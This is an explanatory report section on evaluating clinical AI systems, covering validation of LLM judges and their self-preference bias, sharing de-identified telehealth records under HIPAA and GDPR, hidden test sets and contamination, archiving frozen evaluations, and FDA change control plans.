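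Several other studies report favourable results for model judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 66 to 96 percent agreement with experts across 13 studies, with a median of 83 percent. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a jury was within one level of clinicians' scores 79 to 93 percent of the time. This is a lenient test, since on a five-point scale a judge that always answered 3 would pass whenever the clinician chose 2, 3 or 4. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models gave in to simulated emergency patients. Its panel of judges reached kappas of 0.94 and 0.96 with two clinicians, but never used the category for avoiding the issue, which the clinicians applied to 5 and 11 percent of the 95 conversations.

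Judges have done worse when comparing the overall quality of answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), they generally agreed with specialists about which AI tool was best but ranked the others differently. Combining the judges didn't help, as their average correlation with the specialists was −0.067, essentially zero. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two other studies with unfavourable results. In one, the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. In the other, ratings by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators.

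These studies used different tasks and statistics, so they don't give one accuracy figure for LLM judges. They suggest that a judge is more reliable when asked a narrow question, such as whether two diagnoses match, than when asked to rate overall quality. A team still has to test its judge on its own cases.

### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may also be biased towards answers from its own model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges ranked it, by an average of 1.22 places. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

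The researchers hid from the judges which model had written each answer. When they revealed the names, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions. Removing the rubric made little difference. The judges may rank answers higher for a familiar style or way of reasoning, and if so, hiding the names can't remove the bias. The comparison shows that judges rate their own answers more favourably than other models do. It doesn't show whose ranking is closer to a physician's, because physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers.

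Self-preference bias also persists when models grade against yes-or-no criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5 raised its own HealthBench score by about 4 points out of 100 compared with its treatment of other models. The smallest Gemma model raised its own by nearly 11, while the Llama models showed no strong bias. This comparison used a vote among five models as its reference, not physicians' grades. The bias was larger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. But they also found it in programming tasks, where software could check the answers, so differences of opinion don't fully explain it.

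Afrasyab found a similar effect among judges from four companies, and excluding the judge from GPT-5.5's own company changed which model appeared safest. But Bassett and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured their own models. The judges in that study compared each diagnosis with a reference answer, which may reduce the influence of stylistic preferences.

The simplest precaution is to use a judge model from a different company than the system's model. Outsiders can't always do this, because a telehealth company may not disclose which model its product uses. In that case, a jury of models from several companies is better than a single judge, and the team should report each judge's result separately. Pombal and colleagues found that a jury reduced the bias without eliminating it, so people still need to check the grades.

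### A validation routine

The telehealth team can check its judge on the 500 visits as follows:

1. Fix the grading rule, the judge's snapshot and its prompt before grading the 500 visits, using other visits to develop them. *DistressBench* chose its jury from 455 possible combinations, so its developers tested the choice on cases that they hadn't used to make it. The kappa on those cases was 0.726.
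2. Let the judge grade every visit. Then draw one random sample from the visits it marked as agreements between AI and clinician, and another from those it marked as disagreements. Add every emergency, because a random sample may contain very few.
3. Put the visits in random order. Remove the judge's verdicts and any labels that reveal which diagnosis came from the AI.
4. Have at least two clinicians grade each visit independently, using the same rule as the judge. They should have had no part in building the system or the rubric. A third clinician settles disagreements, and the team keeps the original grades.
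5. Scale the results back up to all 500 visits.

Suppose judge A marks 399 of 500 visits as agreements and 101 as disagreements. Clinicians check 100 of the agreements and all 101 disagreements. They confirm 98 of the 100 agreements, which suggests that about 391 of the 399 are correct. They also find that 34 of the 101 disagreements are really agreements. The estimate is therefore 391 + 34 = 425 agreements, or 85 percent. If the clinicians had checked only the disagreements, the team would have reported 399 + 34 = 433 agreements, or 86.6 percent.

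The scaling also matters for the judge's error rates. In the visits they checked, the clinicians found 98 true matches that the judge had identified and 34 that it had missed. The 98 represent 391 visits, so the judge's sensitivity is 391 ÷ (391 + 34), or 92 percent. Without scaling, it would be 98 ÷ 132, or 74 percent. With about 200 human grades, this method gives a margin of error of about 4 points for similar patients, compared with 6 for the correction formula, because the clinicians check all the visits where this judge is most often wrong.

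The team should decide before checking the grader what result it needs to pass. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) is a useful example in most respects. Three senior physicians graded 159 randomly chosen answers without seeing each other's grades or the automated grader's. The grader would pass if its agreement score was at least as high as the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval included their average. The second condition is too generous because a smaller sample widens the interval, which makes it easier to pass. All 159 answers also came from one model, so the check couldn't show whether the grader scores other models differently.

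For a stricter check, the team could set a fixed limit, requiring the judge's score to be within 2 points of the human estimate, with no missed emergencies among the visits the clinicians checked. If the judge fails, the team can publish the human estimate instead. It should also keep the checked answers and the clinicians' grades to test a replacement when the provider retires the judge's snapshot.

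## Giving other researchers access to private patient records

A second team with the same model, prompts and grader still can't re-run the telehealth study without the records of the 500 visits. The company that holds these records usually can't post them online, but it can let outsiders check its work in other ways.

### Why telehealth records are hard to share

Suppose the woman with burning urination had typed, "It started on Saturday at my sister Dana's wedding, and I'm the only kindergarten teacher in town, so I can't keep leaving the class." Software would have to recognise a name, a date and a revealing job in ordinary sentences, which is harder than deleting a phone number from a labelled database field. Clinicians' notes are also difficult because they contain many abbreviations. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of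 Protected Health Information* gives the example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio.

Some patients remain identifiable after their names are removed. HHS gives the example of a woman who gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once, which the media reported. Chat logs contain many smaller clues of this kind because patients explain their illnesses by talking about their lives.

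Recordings are even harder to share, since a face or a voice can identify someone. A company can release a transcript instead, but the transcript won't show that the patient was pale or short of breath. If the AI system used the video, nobody can re-run it from the transcript.

Consent and ownership also limit sharing. Patients described their symptoms to get treatment, and the forms they accepted may not mention outside researchers. The company may want to keep the records to train its own models, or its contracts with clinics and insurers may forbid sharing them.

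### Legal routes in the United States

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, or HIPAA. Its Privacy Rule covers health plans, healthcare providers that carry out certain standard transactions electronically, and contractors that handle patient information for them. The rule normally applies to a telehealth company that bills insurers, but it may not apply to a chatbot company that only sells subscriptions, though other privacy laws can.

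According to eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the government's online text of the rule, a company can de-identify records by either of two methods. The simpler one is **Safe Harbor**. The company removes 18 types of identifier, including those of the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

1. Names
2. Places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a zip code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover
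3. Dates related to the patient, except the year, and ages over 89
4. Telephone numbers
5. Fax numbers
6. Email addresses
7. Social Security numbers
8. Medical record numbers
9. Health plan numbers
10. Account numbers
11. Certificate and licence numbers
12. Vehicle identifiers, including licence plates
13. Device identifiers and serial numbers
14. Web addresses
15. IP addresses
16. Biometric identifiers, including fingerprints and voice prints
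17. Full-face photographs and comparable images
18. Any other unique number, characteristic or code

The company must also not know of any way to identify a patient from what remains. Both requirements apply to free text. In HHS's examples, the company must remove a note that the patient is executive vice president of the state university, but it can keep a stray "Newark, NJ" if nobody can tell what it refers to. It can also keep clinicians' names.

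Removing the dates can also hide which version of the AI system handled each visit. The company can solve this by labelling each visit with the version.

The other method is **Expert Determination**. The company hires someone with experience in statistical methods of de-identification. This expert considers who will receive the records and what else they could look up, then changes or removes details until the risk of identification is "very small", and documents the methods and results. HHS sets no numerical limit for this risk and requires no particular qualification. Some experts put a time limit on their approval, because new data sources can make identification easier.

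This method takes more work but suits telehealth better. An expert can keep the month of a visit if it matters to the study, and can remove the combination of a rare disease and an unusual job even when neither is on the list. A company can also release different versions to different teams, one with exact ages and broad locations and another with broad ages and exact locations, as long as nobody can combine them to identify a patient.

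HHS acknowledges that both methods leave some risk that patients could be identified. Once a company has de-identified the records properly, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts their use, but the company can still ask recipients to promise not to identify anyone. It can also give each visit a code and keep a list linking the codes to the original records, so that if a replicator finds something odd in visit 217, the company can check the original. The code can't be derived from the patient's information. HHS treats even a hash of that information as identifying unless the company adds a secret key.

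A **limited data set** keeps more detail. The company removes 16 types of identifier but can leave in dates, towns and full zip codes. The result is still protected health information, so the company can release it only for research, public health or healthcare operations, and only under a data use agreement. The agreement must state who may use the records and for what. Recipients must protect the records, report any violations and promise not to identify or contact patients.

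This is often the best route for a re-run by a known university team, because the records keep their dates and the data use agreement gives the company some control. The team must hold any agents to whom it gives the records to the same restrictions, so it needs suitable terms from a model provider before sending it the visits. HHS allows a company to combine a data use agreement with a business associate agreement, the contract HIPAA requires with outside firms that handle patient information.

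Companies must also disclose only what the purpose requires, and they need a specific justification for releasing a whole medical record. Re-running an evaluation usually requires only the reference answer and the text that went into the prompt. Checking whether the original team trimmed the record properly requires more of the record, so the request should explain why it is needed.

### How European law differs

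Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data are personal if someone could identify the patient by means they are reasonably likely to use. The GDPR has no equivalent of the 18-item list, so a file that meets Safe Harbor may still be personal data in Europe. Replacing names with codes doesn't make the data anonymous for an organisation that keeps the key. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), however, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone.

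Researchers who use identifiable health data under the GDPR need a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent or scientific research with safeguards. The European Health Data Space, a regulation the EU adopted in 2025, will let researchers apply to national bodies for access to records inside secure systems. At adoption, most of these rules were due to apply from March 2029.

### What each route lets a replicator check

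| Route | What a replicator can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Data on request | Whatever the supplied records allow, often including a full re-run | Everything, if the authors don't reply |
| Credentialed access | Cases, reference answers and calculations; a re-run on the team's own computers | Results from commercial APIs that the access agreement rules out |
| Secure enclave | Cases, reference answers and calculations | A re-run, unless the system works inside the enclave |
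| Federated evaluation | Whether the result holds at other sites | Why sites differ, since the replicator can't read the cases |
| Private test set run by a host | How a new system scores on the same hidden cases | The quality of the cases and reference answers, unless the host permits an audit |
| Synthetic or rewritten cases | Whether the code, prompts and grader work, and whether the system makes obvious mistakes | The published score on real patients |

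**Data on request** is the easiest option for authors to promise. *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) describes requests for data from 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share it. Only 254 replied, and 123 (6.8 percent of the 1,792) supplied the data.

Researchers share data more often when journals require it. In *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials* (2018), Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues sought data from 37 trials published in two medical journals with such a requirement. They obtained usable data for 17 (46 percent) and fully reproduced the main results of 14. Neither study was about telehealth, where privacy gives authors another reason to refuse. A reviewer should therefore give little weight to "available on reasonable request" unless the paper also says who decides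 on requests, on what conditions and how quickly.

With **credentialed access**, researchers follow a standard procedure to get patient records instead of relying on the authors' goodwill. PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data run by researchers at MIT, uses it for MIMIC, a collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Researchers must take a course in human subjects research, apply for approval and sign a data use agreement. Under the agreement, they may use the data only for scientific research, and those who openly publish results must contribute their code to an open repository.

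Two teams with this access can use the same version of the records, so any difference between their results can't come from the records themselves. But they can't ask the hospital whether a recorded diagnosis was right. They also can't use MIMIC to confirm a result about telehealth, because it consists of hospital records.

A **secure enclave** is a locked computing environment where approved researchers can read and analyse records but can't download them. Staff check the results before researchers can take them out. Enclaves work well for recomputation and for clinicians who want to regrade a sample of visits. They are less suitable for re-running a commercial system, because most enclaves block the internet connection that an API needs.

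### PhysioNet's rules on commercial models

PhysioNet's agreement forbids researchers from sharing access to the records with third parties, including by sending the records through an API. In *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), PhysioNet suggested some services that researchers could still use, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service if the researcher opted out of human review of the data.

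PhysioNet's current notice, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), strongly recommends running models locally and doesn't recommend any particular service. Researchers who use a cloud service or API must verify that the provider won't retain the data, train on it or let people review it. PhysioNet warns that a provider's promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because the service may still log or cache requests. If researchers can't fully verify what happens to the data, they must not use the service.

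The notice is confusing because it repeats the ban on APIs and then gives conditions for using them. A cautious team would assume that meeting the conditions isn't the same as having permission, and would ask PhysioNet before sending any data to an API. A team can avoid the question by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but a MIMIC study that tested a commercial model may be hard to re-run even for researchers who have the records.

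The restrictions also apply to datasets and models that researchers derive from the records. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) treat these as sensitive and ask researchers to share them through PhysioNet under the same agreement. A team whose model outputs quote the notes should therefore deposit those outputs on PhysioNet rather than in a public code repository.

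### Sending the model to the data

In **federated evaluation**, the records stay where they are and the model is sent to them. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an open platform for this. An organiser registers a benchmark as a set of containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. One container prepares the data, others hold the reference models and another calculates the scores. After an administrator approves the benchmark, each hospital runs it on its own records.

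If three telehealth companies ran the same container, a replicator could learn whether a score of 85 percent holds for other patients. But if one company's score were 70 percent, the replicator couldn't read its visit records to find out why. The patients might have been sicker, the notes might have been shorter, or the data preparation might have failed. The organiser can reduce this problem by asking each company to report scores by complaint and age group and to have a clinician read a sample of the disagreements.

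*Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) points out other limits of MedPerf, which relies on preparation software written for each benchmark and has no complete system for translating between record formats. Outsiders can't explore a site's data, and the site has to run the benchmark itself. The paper presents another platform and criticizes MedPerf partly for not training models, which it isn't meant to do, but the other limits matter for evaluation too.

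### Sending the model to a host

A host can also keep a **private test set** and run other people's models on it. MedHELM, a collection of medical benchmarks led by Stanford University, does this for some of its tests. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes 35 benchmarks, of which 14 are public, 7 require approval and 14 are private. The team withholds the private ones to protect patients, comply with regulations and keep the cases out of models' training data.

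*MedHELM*, the documentation from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), describes who can repeat each type of test. Anyone can run the public benchmarks, credentialed users can run those that require approval, and only authorised members of the organisation can run the private ones. Outsiders can download the results and rebuild the leaderboard to check how the scores produce the ranking, but for 40 percent of the benchmarks they have to trust Stanford's cases and reference answers. The supplied settings also refer to Stanford Health Care's model deployments, so another hospital has to substitute its own and record the change.

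The running costs are modest for a large institution. Bedi and colleagues estimate that testing nine models on all 35 benchmarks costs at most $11,739 in model fees. Preparing the cases and checking the answers take far more work than running the models, but a host can reuse that work each time a company releases a new model.

### Replacing the real cases

A company can publish **synthetic cases**, which it invents, or **rewritten cases**, in which it changes the details of real visits. Anyone can send these to any model. They are useful for testing code and finding obvious mistakes, such as failing to recognise a heart attack.

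Scores on synthetic or rewritten records may not carry over to real patients. Bedi and colleagues argue that synthetic data can't replicate the ambiguities, inconsistencies and shorthand of real records. Rewriting can also change how a model responds, as Gourabathina and colleagues found with patients' messages.

The company can measure this effect by running its system on 100 real visits and on rewritten versions of the same visits. If the system scores 85 percent on the real visits and 84 percent on the rewritten ones, and most of the individual answers match, the rewritten set is a reasonable substitute for the real records when testing that system. If the second score is 93 percent instead, the rewriting has probably made the cases too easy. The company should publish both scores and have someone check the rewritten cases for identifying details, because a rare combination of facts can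 identify a patient even after the name and age are changed.

### When the model is private too

To test a telehealth company's system on its own patients, a hospital could send their records to the company, but this gives an outside firm the patients' information. The company could instead install the system at the hospital, but hospital staff could then copy the prompts, filters or model parameters.

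This problem is smaller for a re-run on the company's own visits, because the company already has those records and sending them through its system again reveals nothing new to it. Outsiders need control over the test. A university team could receive the visits as a limited data set, send them to a test version of the system in random order and save the answers itself. The company wouldn't have to reveal its prompts, and it couldn't omit failures unnoticed.

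For new patients from another institution, several arrangements protect both sides:

- **A private API under contract.** The hospital sends records to the company under a business associate agreement that forbids retention and training. The company keeps its software, but the hospital has to trust it to follow the contract. The supplier of the underlying language model must accept equivalent terms.
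- **A neutral host.** The hospital and the company both deposit their material with a university or testing laboratory, which runs the evaluation and releases only the agreed results. Both have to trust the host, and someone has to pay for it.
- **Confidential computing.** Special processors keep the program and records encrypted in memory while they work, so that the owner of the computer can't read either. The processor can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it ran. This protects the company's property and gives the replicator evidence of which version was tested. The hardware can have security flaws, however, and the outputs may still quote the records, so the parties might release only the grades.

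A sealed container or confidential computer prevents patient records from leaving the hospital only if the whole AI system runs inside it. If the product calls another company's model through an API, the records still leave the hospital unless that company also agrees to place a copy of its model inside.

### Do published cases leak into training data?

Companies and benchmark developers also argue for secrecy because the internet text used to train language models may include published test cases. If a model's training data contained test questions or answers, which is called **contamination**, its score may partly reflect memorization.

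Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, looked for contamination in 2,576 medical exam questions from three public sets. They showed twelve models only the answer choices and asked them to reconstruct the missing question. An LLM judge decided whether the result tested the same knowledge as the original. Success rates ranged from 9.3 percent for the weakest model to 26.8 percent for the best. On average, models correctly answered 88.4 percent of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0 percent of the others.

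The paper's own checks suggest that these results are not evidence of memorisation, although they look like it. A model may be able to guess the question from four distinctive diagnoses. Two runs of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked 120 successful reconstructions. Both classed 107 as ones that could have come from the answer choices and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail of the original in any of the 120.

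Nananukul and Kejriwal also gave the models the first half of each of 180 questions and asked them to complete the text. Naming the question's source hardly helped. The models produced near-exact completions in 10 of 2,160 attempts when the prompt named the source and 4 of 2,160 when it didn't.

A simpler explanation for the 7.4-point gap in accuracy is that easy questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct. When the researchers compared different models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that memorisation explains the high scores. It can't rule out contamination, because nobody outside the companies knows what the models' training data contained, and a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to repeat it.

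The study also shows the drawbacks of secrecy. One of the benchmarks, MedMCQA, has an official test set whose answers aren't public, so the researchers had to use a different part of the dataset. Because the questions were public, they could look for mistakes. All twelve models missed the same 107 questions across the study's four benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the official answer to be wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than an alternative in 65 of them. One question referred to a figure that the dataset didn't include. Clinicians haven't confirmed these judgements, but outsiders couldn't have questioned the answers if the test had been hidden.

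For private telehealth visits, the company's own use of the records is a bigger concern than the system having seen them on the internet. The company may have trained its system on past visits or used them to adjust its prompts, and some of those visits could be in the evaluation. Keeping the cases from the public doesn't prevent this. The company should state when it fixed the system and whether any test visit, or another visit by the same patient, was in its development data.

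### Auditing a hidden test set

A host can keep its cases secret and still let others check them:

1. **Fix the cases.** Before testing any system, the host publishes a hash of the case file, with random text added, so that an auditor can detect later changes.
2. **Describe the cases.** The host publishes the dates covered, the patients' ages, the main complaints, the number of emergencies and the reasons for excluding visits. It combines small groups that could identify someone.
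3. **Let independent clinicians inspect a sample.** The auditor, and not the host, draws the sample at random. Working inside a secure enclave, the clinicians check whether the reference diagnosis fits the record, whether the text gives the answer away and whether any patient appears twice. If they find no errors in 100 randomly chosen cases, the error rate in the full set is probably below 3 percent.
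4. **Test the scoring.** The auditor submits a program that always answers "acute cystitis". If 40 of the 500 reference diagnoses are acute cystitis, it should score exactly 8 percent. A file of the correct answers should score 100 percent.
5. **Limit and record the attempts.** A company that can submit 50 versions of its system can tune it to the test using the scores alone. The host should publish the number of attempts by each company.
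6. **Replace the cases.** Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend keeping some questions private, adding new ones on a fixed schedule and reporting separate scores for questions released after a model's training ended. The host could replace 100 cases a year and publish de-identified versions of the old ones, so that outsiders can eventually look for mistakes.

The host also has to protect the cases during testing. Unless a reliable agreement stops the provider of a commercial API from keeping the cases or training on them, a single test could put them in the next model's training data. A host that sells one of the systems under test should let someone else choose the auditor.

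## Freezing and archiving the evaluation

Files tend to change after a study ends. Someone removes a duplicate visit, updates the analysis code or saves new outputs over the old ones, and a year later nobody can tell which version produced the published figure of 85 percent. A team can avoid this by freezing the pipeline, which means fixing the cases, code, prompts, settings, model identifiers and outputs and archiving them together.

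### The procedure

The order matters, because some of these steps are worth little once the team has seen its results.

1. Register the protocol. A registry such as the Open Science Framework keeps a dated copy that the team can't quietly alter. The protocol names one primary measure, such as the share of the 500 visits in which the system's first diagnosis matches the clinician's. It also states the number of runs, how timeouts count and how much of the records the team has already seen, since in a retrospective study the answers exist before the plan does.
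2. Lock the case list. Save the code of every included visit, the reasons for excluding others and the exact text that the system will receive.
3. Put the software in a container, so that others can run it with the same versions of everything it needs. Record the container's hash and not just its label, because a label such as "latest" can later point to a different container. A container doesn't include the graphics processor or a commercial model that the program reaches through an API.
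4. Fix the prompts and settings in files that the software reads, so that nobody types them in by hand. Then rehearse on a few development visits, because people are tempted to change things when the real run crashes halfway.
5. Run the evaluation. The software should write each run to a new folder.
6. Store every raw output and grade with its time, the model name in the request and the name that the provider returned. Keep the failures and retries as well.
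7. Compute a hash of every file, the short string that changes if the file does, and list it with the file's size in a manifest. Hashing the manifest then gives one string that covers the whole archive.
8. Deposit the archive in a repository that issues a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent reference to a fixed version. A GitHub page isn't enough, because its owner can edit or delete it.
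9. Log every later change. The old version stays where it is, and the new one gets its own DOI and an entry such as "14 April 2026: removed visit 217, a duplicate; concordance rises from 85.0 to 85.2 percent".

The team should also hash the case list and prompts before the run and add the hashes to the registration. Hashes first published with the results can't show that the team chose its cases in advance.

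Raw outputs are worth saving even when the analysis uses only the extracted answers, because the code that extracts them can affect the result. *MeditronFO* compared the model OLMo-2-32B before and after medical training. The main analysis counted an answer as wrong if the software couldn't find a letter in the expected place, and the training appeared to raise average accuracy by 4.9 points. With more lenient software, the gain was only 1.7 points, because the original model had often answered in an unexpected format. Researchers couldn't have checked this from the extracted letters alone.

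### Saved outputs and saved models

Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, show how to freeze a study that depends on commercial models. They tested software that asks patients follow-up questions before a chatbot answers. The tests used 1,034 diagnosis cases from simulated patients and 487 questions about food. They ran three methods with five language models on both tasks, which produced 30 files of predictions.

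Abbasian and colleagues froze the requested model identifiers, the prompts, the evidence given to the models and the outputs, and computed SHA-256 hashes. Their software checks each file against a manifest and then recalculates the published tables offline. New model calls go into a separate folder so they can't overwrite the originals. The researchers treat any new call as a replication attempt, because the provider may have changed the model and the output can vary even if it hasn't. A new call is really a re-run, though, because the cases stay the same.

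Outsiders can't do the recalculation until they have the files, which the researchers promise to release with the peer-reviewed version. The paper already includes the hash of the test-case file, so readers will be able to confirm that the released cases are the ones it describes.

The study froze only the names of the models, and identifiers such as gpt-5.5 contain no date. The paper is also unclear about how the models were accessed. The methods section lists Claude Opus 4.8 under Anthropic, but an appendix table shows the requests going through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The saved manifests should show which route was used.

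The *MeditronFO* models are open, and their release includes the weights, training data, code and judge prompts, so another team can re-run the evaluation or even retrain the models. Training the smallest model took 51 minutes on eight graphics processors.

The results still vary slightly between runs. The paper attributes this to continuous batching, in which the server adds new requests to a batch as others finish. When a judge model assessed the same 576 pairs of answers twice, its agreement with clinicians was 0.583 the first time and 0.585 the second, although the method involved no random sampling. When the researchers retrained the 70-billion-parameter model on half as many machines, its average on four sets of exam questions fell from 55.9 to 55.2 percent, a larger difference but one that could be due to chance.

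Even this release is incomplete, because copyright prevented the researchers from sharing the medical guidelines they used to write some of the training questions. They published a list of sources and code to download them, but some of the guidelines will have changed by the time another team runs the code.

A team that uses an open-weight model should save the model's outputs as well as its weights, because running the saved weights again may not reproduce those outputs exactly.

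### A sample manifest

Abbasian and colleagues could plan to release everything because their patients were simulated, but a telehealth team working with real patient records has to separate the files it can release from those it can't. This manifest covers ten runs on the invented study's 500 visits. A real one would also list each file's size and hash.

| File | Contents | Access |
|---|---|---|
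| protocol.pdf | Registered protocol and primary measure | Public |
| selection.csv | Numbers of included and excluded visits, with reasons | Public |
| container.txt | Instructions for building the container, and its hash | Public |
| prompts.zip | Prompts for the system and the judge, with worked examples | Public |
| settings.json | Model identifiers, access route, settings and tools | Public |
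| runs.csv | 5,000 rows with a random visit code, run number, time, returned model name and grade | Public |
| analysis.py | Code for every published figure | Public |
| changes.txt | Log of later changes | Public |
| cases.jsonl | Text that the system received for each visit | Enclave |
| reference.csv | Clinicians' diagnoses | Enclave |
| outputs.jsonl | 5,000 raw outputs, which may quote the records | Enclave |
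| grades.jsonl | Judge's explanations and the clinicians' check grades | Enclave |
| guidelines.zip | 412 guideline documents | Enclave, for copyright reasons; list of titles and versions public |
| records.zip | Complete records of included and excluded visits | Auditor only |
| requests.log | Company's original request logs | Auditor only |
| key.csv | Link between visit codes and patients | Stays with the company, which looks up visits for the auditor |
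| filter.txt | Wording of the self-harm filter | Auditor only until 1 March 2028, then public |

Anyone can use the public files to recompute the 85.0 percent and see how much the runs differed, but they have to trust the grades. A researcher in the enclave can regrade the outputs. Only the auditor can find out whether the team trimmed a record too late, excluded awkward visits or left out a bad run.

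The manifest should be public even though many of the files aren't. Someone who gains access to the enclave in 2028 can then confirm that it holds the same case file as in 2026.

### What freezing cannot do

Freezing an evaluation preserves its result but doesn't show that the result holds for new patients or new versions of the system. In the study by Abbasian and colleagues, three respiratory illnesses made up 68 percent of the diagnosis cases, and a program played the patient and always answered yes or no correctly. Anyone who recalculates the tables will get the same figures, but real patients misremember, hesitate and answer a different question from the one asked. The researchers say the study doesn't establish how well the software works with real patients.

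Freezing an evaluation also preserves any flaws in the comparison. The models put the exact reference diagnosis first in 58 to 71 percent of cases with the follow-up questions, and in at most 11 percent without them. The paper attributes the difference to the extra information, but the wording of the answers probably contributed. An answer counted as exact only if it matched the name of the reference diagnosis letter for letter, ignoring capitals and spacing. Models using the follow-up method chose from a list of candidate names, whereas the others had to come up with the name themselves.

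One prompt in the follow-up method also included an instruction to prefer viral to bacterial sinusitis unless certain signs were present, and viral sinusitis was the reference diagnosis in 29 percent of the cases. When the researchers grouped diagnoses by standard medical codes, the gap was smaller but still large, at 79 to 81 percent against 27 to 46 percent. Readers can notice these problems because the paper prints its prompts, and they could use the saved outputs to try a fairer grading rule.

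Hashes can't reveal that a team deleted a bad run before computing them, because the manifest will still match the remaining files. Registration makes such a deletion harder to hide, because readers can compare the number of runs the team registered with the number in the archive. An auditor can also compare the archive with the provider's billing records, which the team doesn't control.

### Is a frozen model obsolete by publication?

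Critics of freezing can object that providers retire model snapshots within a year or two, so the evaluated model may be unavailable by the time the paper is published. A hospital choosing a product would then learn little from the score, because it couldn't buy the system that was tested.

The team can run the same frozen test on each new version of the model. Suppose the old version matched the clinicians in 425 of the 500 visits (85 percent) and the new one matches in 440 (88 percent), with 30 visits changing from a mismatch to a match and 15 changing the other way. With one run of each version, the 95 percent interval for the improvement on similar patients is about 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points. The company should read the 15 new mismatches before it switches, because two missed emergencies among them could matter more than the overall gain.

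If the judge has also changed, the team should regrade the old version's saved outputs with the new judge before comparing the two.

The prompt is harder to keep constant because the old one may not suit the new model. If the team changes the prompt too, however, it cannot tell whether the model or the prompt caused a change in the results. The team can test the new model with both prompts, provided that it develops the new prompt on visits outside the evaluation. The result with the old prompt shows the effect of changing only the model, while the result with the new prompt is closer to what patients will receive.

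A frozen test also becomes less reliable over time, because a company that keeps choosing the version with the best score gradually tunes its product to those 500 visits. Medical guidelines change too, so an antibiotic that was the right answer in 2026 may be wrong in 2029. The team should keep the original set for comparison and add recent visits with their own reference answers. If the two sets give different results, the recent set is the better indicator of how the product performs on current patients.

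### How the FDA handles planned updates

Medical device regulators have a similar problem, because a company may want to update its software after the regulator has reviewed it. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a manufacturer can include a plan for certain updates in its application to market the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application for each one.

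Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, a predetermined change control plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The modification protocol explains how the company will develop, test and introduce them. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the company will reduce the risks.

For a hypothetical device that recommends how urgently patients need care, the planned change might replace one dated model snapshot with a specific successor. The protocol could require ten runs of a frozen test, with agreement falling by no more than 2 points and no increase in missed emergencies. The impact assessment might identify a risk that the new model reassures patients too readily, and include a clinician review of the model's first 200 cases. FDA slides on a draft version for all medical devices likewise call for the company to define acceptance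 criteria beforehand.

The FDA wants the list of changes to contain "only a few, specific modifications" that a company can verify and validate, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, a summary of that draft by the law firm King & Spalding. Permission to switch to whatever model a supplier releases next would probably be too broad. The six examples in the 2024 guidance include software for skin lesions and ventilator settings, but no chatbots.

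### Which clinical chatbots fall outside

These plans apply only to software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, and many clinical chatbots may not. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) traces one exclusion to the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed some decision support software from the definition. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

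- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's history or a guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for those recommendations.

A chatbot that gives a clinician three possible causes of burning urination, with the guideline passages behind each, could meet all four conditions. Its maker could then replace the model overnight without a plan. A chatbot for time-critical decisions might not qualify, because the FDA holds that the clinician may be unable to review the reasoning. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Software that issues a specific diagnosis or treatment directive fails the condition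 about recommendations, although FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the agency's latest changes to that condition "a bit confusing".

This exclusion doesn't cover chatbots for patients, because their users aren't health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. A chatbot intended to diagnose patients could therefore be a device, and its maker could include a change plan in an application. A maker that never applies has no authorised plan.

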